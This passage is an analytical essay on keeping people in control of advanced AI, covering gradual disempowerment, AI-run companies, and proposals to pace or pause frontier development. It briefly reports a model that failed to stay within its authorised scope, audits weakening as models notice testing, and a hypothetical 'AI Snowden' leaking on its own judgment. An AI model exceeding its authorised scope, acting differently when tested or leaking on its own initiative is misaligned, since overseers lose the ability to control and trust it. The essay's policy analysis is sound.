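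This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. Elections still take place, courts still operate, and every agent does what its user asked, but citizens gradually find that the government can function without them and that their only remaining influence is their vote. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain rich in this situation while having little say. In their more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

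Protecting people in one way can weaken them in another. A state could tax AI companies and pay everyone a monthly income to keep them out of poverty. But people would then rely on payments from a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's security would depend on the state continuing to treat them well.

The closest historical parallel is the *rentier state*, which lives on oil or similar revenue and so can ignore its citizens. The evidence from such states is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and didn't find that growing reliance on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Retired people don't fit the argument well either, since they do little paid work but receive a large share of public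 spending in most democracies, partly because they vote. However, Norway and countries with many pensioners still need most adults to work, obey the law and staff the police, so they are weak evidence about a state that needs almost nobody.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed what was happening and tried to stop it, competition would put those who held back at a disadvantage. A company that insisted on close human oversight would be slower than its rivals, and a country that did so might fall behind its neighbours. This is a prediction, but there are early signs of the pressure. At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, people ended up reviewing a smaller share of the code changes.

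### Refusing to let AI run companies

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several remedies. Governments could track AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, require human oversight of critical decisions, and restrict AI systems from owning assets. They could also tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. People could have their own AI delegates to argue for their interests. But Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a restriction the more money it costs them. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

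Narayanan considers AI-run companies dystopian even if the AI is aligned, and thinks people should refuse to allow them. In the keynote on AI as Normal Technology, he says they would damage human dignity and democracy. He adds that people who treat this future as inevitable and hope alignment will make it safe seem to him to be against safety. He agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that well-behaved AI isn't enough, but he is much more confident than they are that people can choose a different future. One reason is that organisations adapt slowly. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electricity, which suggests there may be decades to make policy.

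That timetable is doubtful for companies that already work mainly with software. Claude's share of "led" work at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. It is also easier to ban AI ownership than dependence on AI. British companies must already have at least one human director, but a human chief executive who signs whatever her AI system recommends would comply with such a law, and might well outcompete one who stops to think. To have much effect, the law would have to require her to understand major decisions well enough to explain them, and to be able to carry out an alternative.

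*It's 2030 and we fucked up* puts more faith in voters. It argues that a permanent underclass is untenable as long as democracy survives, because the government would have to respond if AI caused most voters economic pain. But it also warns that AI could undermine democracy. AI officials wouldn't leak, blow the whistle or resign, and legislatures and courts have been slower to adapt to AI than the executive they are supposed to check.

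His remedy is to give courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens strong AI systems for overseeing the government. He opposes an "AI Snowden" that would leak classified information on its own judgment, because it would have more autonomy than he wants any AI to have. It would also often lack the context to tell an abuse of power from a legitimate secret, whereas a human official can at least look for context outside work by reading the news or talking to a neighbour.

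An AI system needs less autonomy to refuse an order than to leak it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI systems could refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. This would restore some of the protection that human officials provide, but only if governments accepted such models. The 2030 essay predicts strong pressure to use models that seldom refuse in classified work, where refusals might matter most.

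### Which decisions can wait for trustworthy AI

Some people would accept a period of weak human control if it led to a superintelligent system that reliably did what people wanted, because that system could solve the remaining problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* examines which problems could wait for such a system. The table gives examples from the paper.

| Task | Can it wait? | Reason |
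|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Largely | Later AI would make most of the early work redundant |
| Preparing for nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, though a few experts would be useful now |
| Deciding how to settle other star systems | Yes, if a temporary ban holds | People could use better AI advice before anyone leaves |
| Preventing a small group from seizing power with AI | No | Less capable AI might be enough, and the group would then control its successors |
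| Setting rules for autonomous weapons | No | Governments are setting precedents now |
| Negotiating treaties and teaching officials about AI | No | Both can take years, even with AI's help |
| Agreeing to share power between the United States and China | No | The winner of a race would have no reason to agree afterwards |

The last case depends on neither country knowing who will win. A guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources has the same average value as a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them, but if those resources are vast, almost any government should prefer the guarantee. Both countries therefore have a reason to make a deal in advance. But the winner could break the deal, so each country would need a way to hold the other to it, and Forethought's paper suggests AI might help provide one.

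AI researchers could also refuse as a group to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines, but this threat will have little effect once AI can do their jobs, so they will lose influence by waiting. This is a small example of the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and Anthropic's index gives some idea of how quickly it could happen.

The paper also recommends agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of very rapid AI progress, such as AI automating half of the labour of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's 26 per cent isn't directly comparable, since a person still supervises the work that Claude leads. But it shows that an agreement would have to specify who does the measuring, because a company approaching a trigger that would restrict it shouldn't be the only one rating its own progress.

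Leaving decisions to trustworthy AI also requires knowing that it is trustworthy. If people can't establish that, they can still delegate decisions as long as they remain able to notice mistakes and reverse them. They shouldn't let AI decide whether to give AI permanent authority, because they couldn't reverse that decision if it turned out badly.

In November, critics accused Anthropic of "Handoverism", meaning a plan to build very powerful AI and hand power over to it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, thinks instead that the company has no plan. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the accusations at length. Mowshowitz thinks that if people can't avoid handing over power without doing something even worse, perhaps they shouldn't build such systems.

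## Slowing AI development to give people time

Training reviewers, testing oversight methods and passing laws all take time, and AI has been improving faster than people have managed to do any of them. Governments and companies could give people more time by slowing AI development. Until 2026, the calls to do this came mainly from outside the industry. By December 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for limits on AI development, and their companies had held back some of their own training.

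### What a delay buys

Suppose AI progress stopped completely for a while and then resumed at its old rate. AI's time horizon would then be shorter than it would otherwise have been by this factor:

factor = 2^(length of pause / doubling time)

If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, a year's pause forgoes three doublings, or an eightfold increase. If it doubles every seven months, the average since 2019, the pause forgoes a 3.3-fold increase. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow while people did some of the things they might want a pause for.

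| Task | Time it takes | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial of people working with AI, such as METR's in 2025 | about 5 months | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| A fast state law, such as California's SB 53 on AI safety | about 9 months | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | about 39 months | 860 times | 48 times |
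| Training a specialist reviewer from scratch | 10 years | a billion times | 145,000 times |

The last row shows that a pause of a year or two is far too short to train a new generation of reviewers, though it should not be read as a forecast. Most of the people reviewing AI's work at the end of such a pause would be those who could already do so at the start. A year is enough to run a trial, or to pass a state law if legislators move quickly.

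A one-off pause also leaves the later growth rate unchanged. If the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every four months, by mid-2028 AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a working year. A year's pause would delay that to mid-2029. If the doubling time instead rose to eight months from now on, AI would reach that point in spring 2030.

A pause would probably delay AI progress by less than its own length, because chipmakers would keep making better chips and researchers would keep having ideas. If companies made up half of the lost progress after resuming, a year's pause would delay AI by six months, and the factor would fall from 8 to 2.8.

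### Proposals from inside the companies

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately, according to Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They wanted the option of a pause but didn't ask for one, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

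Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because learning about powerful AI from the models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a slowdown makes sense now. He believes that if developers had "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

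Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei says some forms of the second are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

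On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

Unlike a single pause, a wait before every new generation of models would slow the growth rate. Suppose each generation takes six months and the time horizon doubles every four months. If the wait added three months to each generation, the doubling time would rise to six months, and in three years the horizon would double six times instead of nine. That would delay progress as much as a one-year pause. The actual effect would be smaller, since people and older models would keep working during the wait.

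Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures improve "and as human capabilities grow", which would tie AI's pace directly to people's.

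To measure capability, OpenAI proposes *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case a week earlier as the company's chief scientist. The model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability given to the actual next token)

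According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set, where lower scores are better, and major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a drop from 0.99 to 0.8 raises the typical probability from 37 to 45 per cent. Pachocki expects more new abilities at around 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to stop at an agreed score until they can monitor AI well enough to continue.

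Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki himself on several weaknesses in the measure. Developers test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without improving its score, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a far stronger system. He also did not set an initial limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

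### Stopping before superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants to restrict AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from this combination, and that people can get most of what they want from AI without it. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very capable but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but only drives. People can direct both without being as good at those tasks themselves.

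Aguirre proposes caps on the computing power used to train and run models, and strict legal liability for developers whose systems come close to combining all three properties. But the distinction is hard to maintain, because today's agents are mostly general models with extra software that lets them act, and anyone who has the model can write that software.

Soares and Yudkowsky want an international halt to work that makes AI more capable. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that nobody should be allowed to run more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring, and that publishing research on more powerful AI methods should be illegal. Governments would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. The Future of Life Institute's milder 2025 open letter calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support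 and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. The letter had over 50,000 signatures when AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

### What has actually slowed down

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September it suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says hurt its competitive position. Reuters reported later that month that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

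On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and doesn't require anyone to slow AI development.

Anthropic has delayed *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model, and that no incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects have continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier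 before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable.

If the time horizon doubles every four months, stopping all AI progress for six weeks would leave it about 21 per cent shorter than it would have been without the pause. One company's delay in one stage of training has a much smaller effect. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the delay.

Governments can act faster than the table suggests when they already have the powers they need. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, Fortune reports. These measures restricted who could use the models but didn't stop the companies from training new ones.

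### Slowing down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' main difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would rather they all slow down than all race, but each does better by racing no matter what the others do.

How much a lone pause can achieve depends on how far ahead the leader is. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a leader with a three-month lead stops for a year, a rival catches up after three months and keeps going. The leader loses a year, and people get at most three extra months.

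If every American company stopped and Chinese companies kept their pace, the world would gain at most 6 to 12 months. Amodei's "extra year or two" is longer than that, so his plan probably needs Chinese cooperation or a larger American lead. He hopes to widen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the lead is already larger than Amodei suggests, especially when judged by whether China could advance the frontier by itself (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

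Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing AI development. Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's suspicion is understandable, since the plan asks it to cooperate on safety while the United States tries to keep it behind. The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but they have not agreed on a pace of development.

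ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown but expected companies to hold back releases, not research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse. But if the company keeps using the model to build the next one, the capability gap keeps growing, and outside researchers must develop their methods on older models.

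### Whether anyone could verify a slowdown

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its pause had happened, since no outsider saw the original date or will see training begin. The author still believes that the schedule moved, because Anthropic's October share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

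Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who could see what a company is training and when. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says the companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's plan is weaker on this point because, according to Diario TI, it specifies neither who would verify the limits nor a penalty for breaking them.

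A complete halt would in some ways be easier to verify than a slowdown. An inspector who finds a large unmonitored AI data centre knows that someone has broken the rules, but she can't tell whether a company is observing a 60-day wait unless she knows which model did which piece of research.

### The cost of waiting

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a slowdown would mean that some people die whom AI could have saved. Suppose a year's delay led to 20 million such deaths, about a quarter of 1 per cent of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of AI killing everyone by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who thinks that risk is negligible will reject the delay, while someone who puts it at several per cent will probably accept it, as long as the delay would reduce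 the risk.

The economic cost of a short pause looks smaller because most companies make little use of the AI they already have. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis finding that generative AI accounted for only 5.7 per cent of working hours by August 2025. This argument applies less to medical research, where a more capable model might find something that present ones can't.

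Some critics suspect that the companies want a slowdown for their own benefit. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, points out in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that training costs billions while most business customers don't use the newest models. Regulation might also hurt cheaper rivals. She may be right about the motive, but that doesn't make the policy bad. If slowing down is profitable, companies should find it easier to agree to.

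### Using the time to improve checking

A pause by itself doesn't make people better at supervising AI. If reviewers would otherwise become unable to follow AI's work in June 2028, a year's pause in which they learn nothing only delays that until June 2029.

Anthropic is using its delay mainly for security and alignment. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have already moved to safety-related work and that more than 100 other employees are following. Protecting a model from theft doesn't help people check its work. Better alignment could reduce how much people need to check, but they would still need a way to confirm that the model was aligned.

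Researchers could use a one-year pause to run missing human trials, such as testing whether critiques or debates help people judge a current frontier model better than seeing its best answer does. They could run these trials without a pause, but by the time the results arrived, the newest models would probably be much more capable than the one tested.

Pachocki expects current methods of auditing AI to become less effective as models become more aware of being tested. He thinks AI will help with safety research, but probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining. He therefore wants limits that lift only when monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning. A pause with a fixed end date would expire even if nothing had improved. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with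 its progress on security by January, but it alone decides what counts as satisfactory.

A milestone could also measure how well people can check AI work. Companies might agree, for example, not to train a more capable model until independent reviewers catch 95 per cent of the serious faults planted in the current one's work. The pause could be short if reviewers reached that level in three months, but if they never did, companies would have to choose between stopping for good and going ahead with systems that people can't check to that standard.
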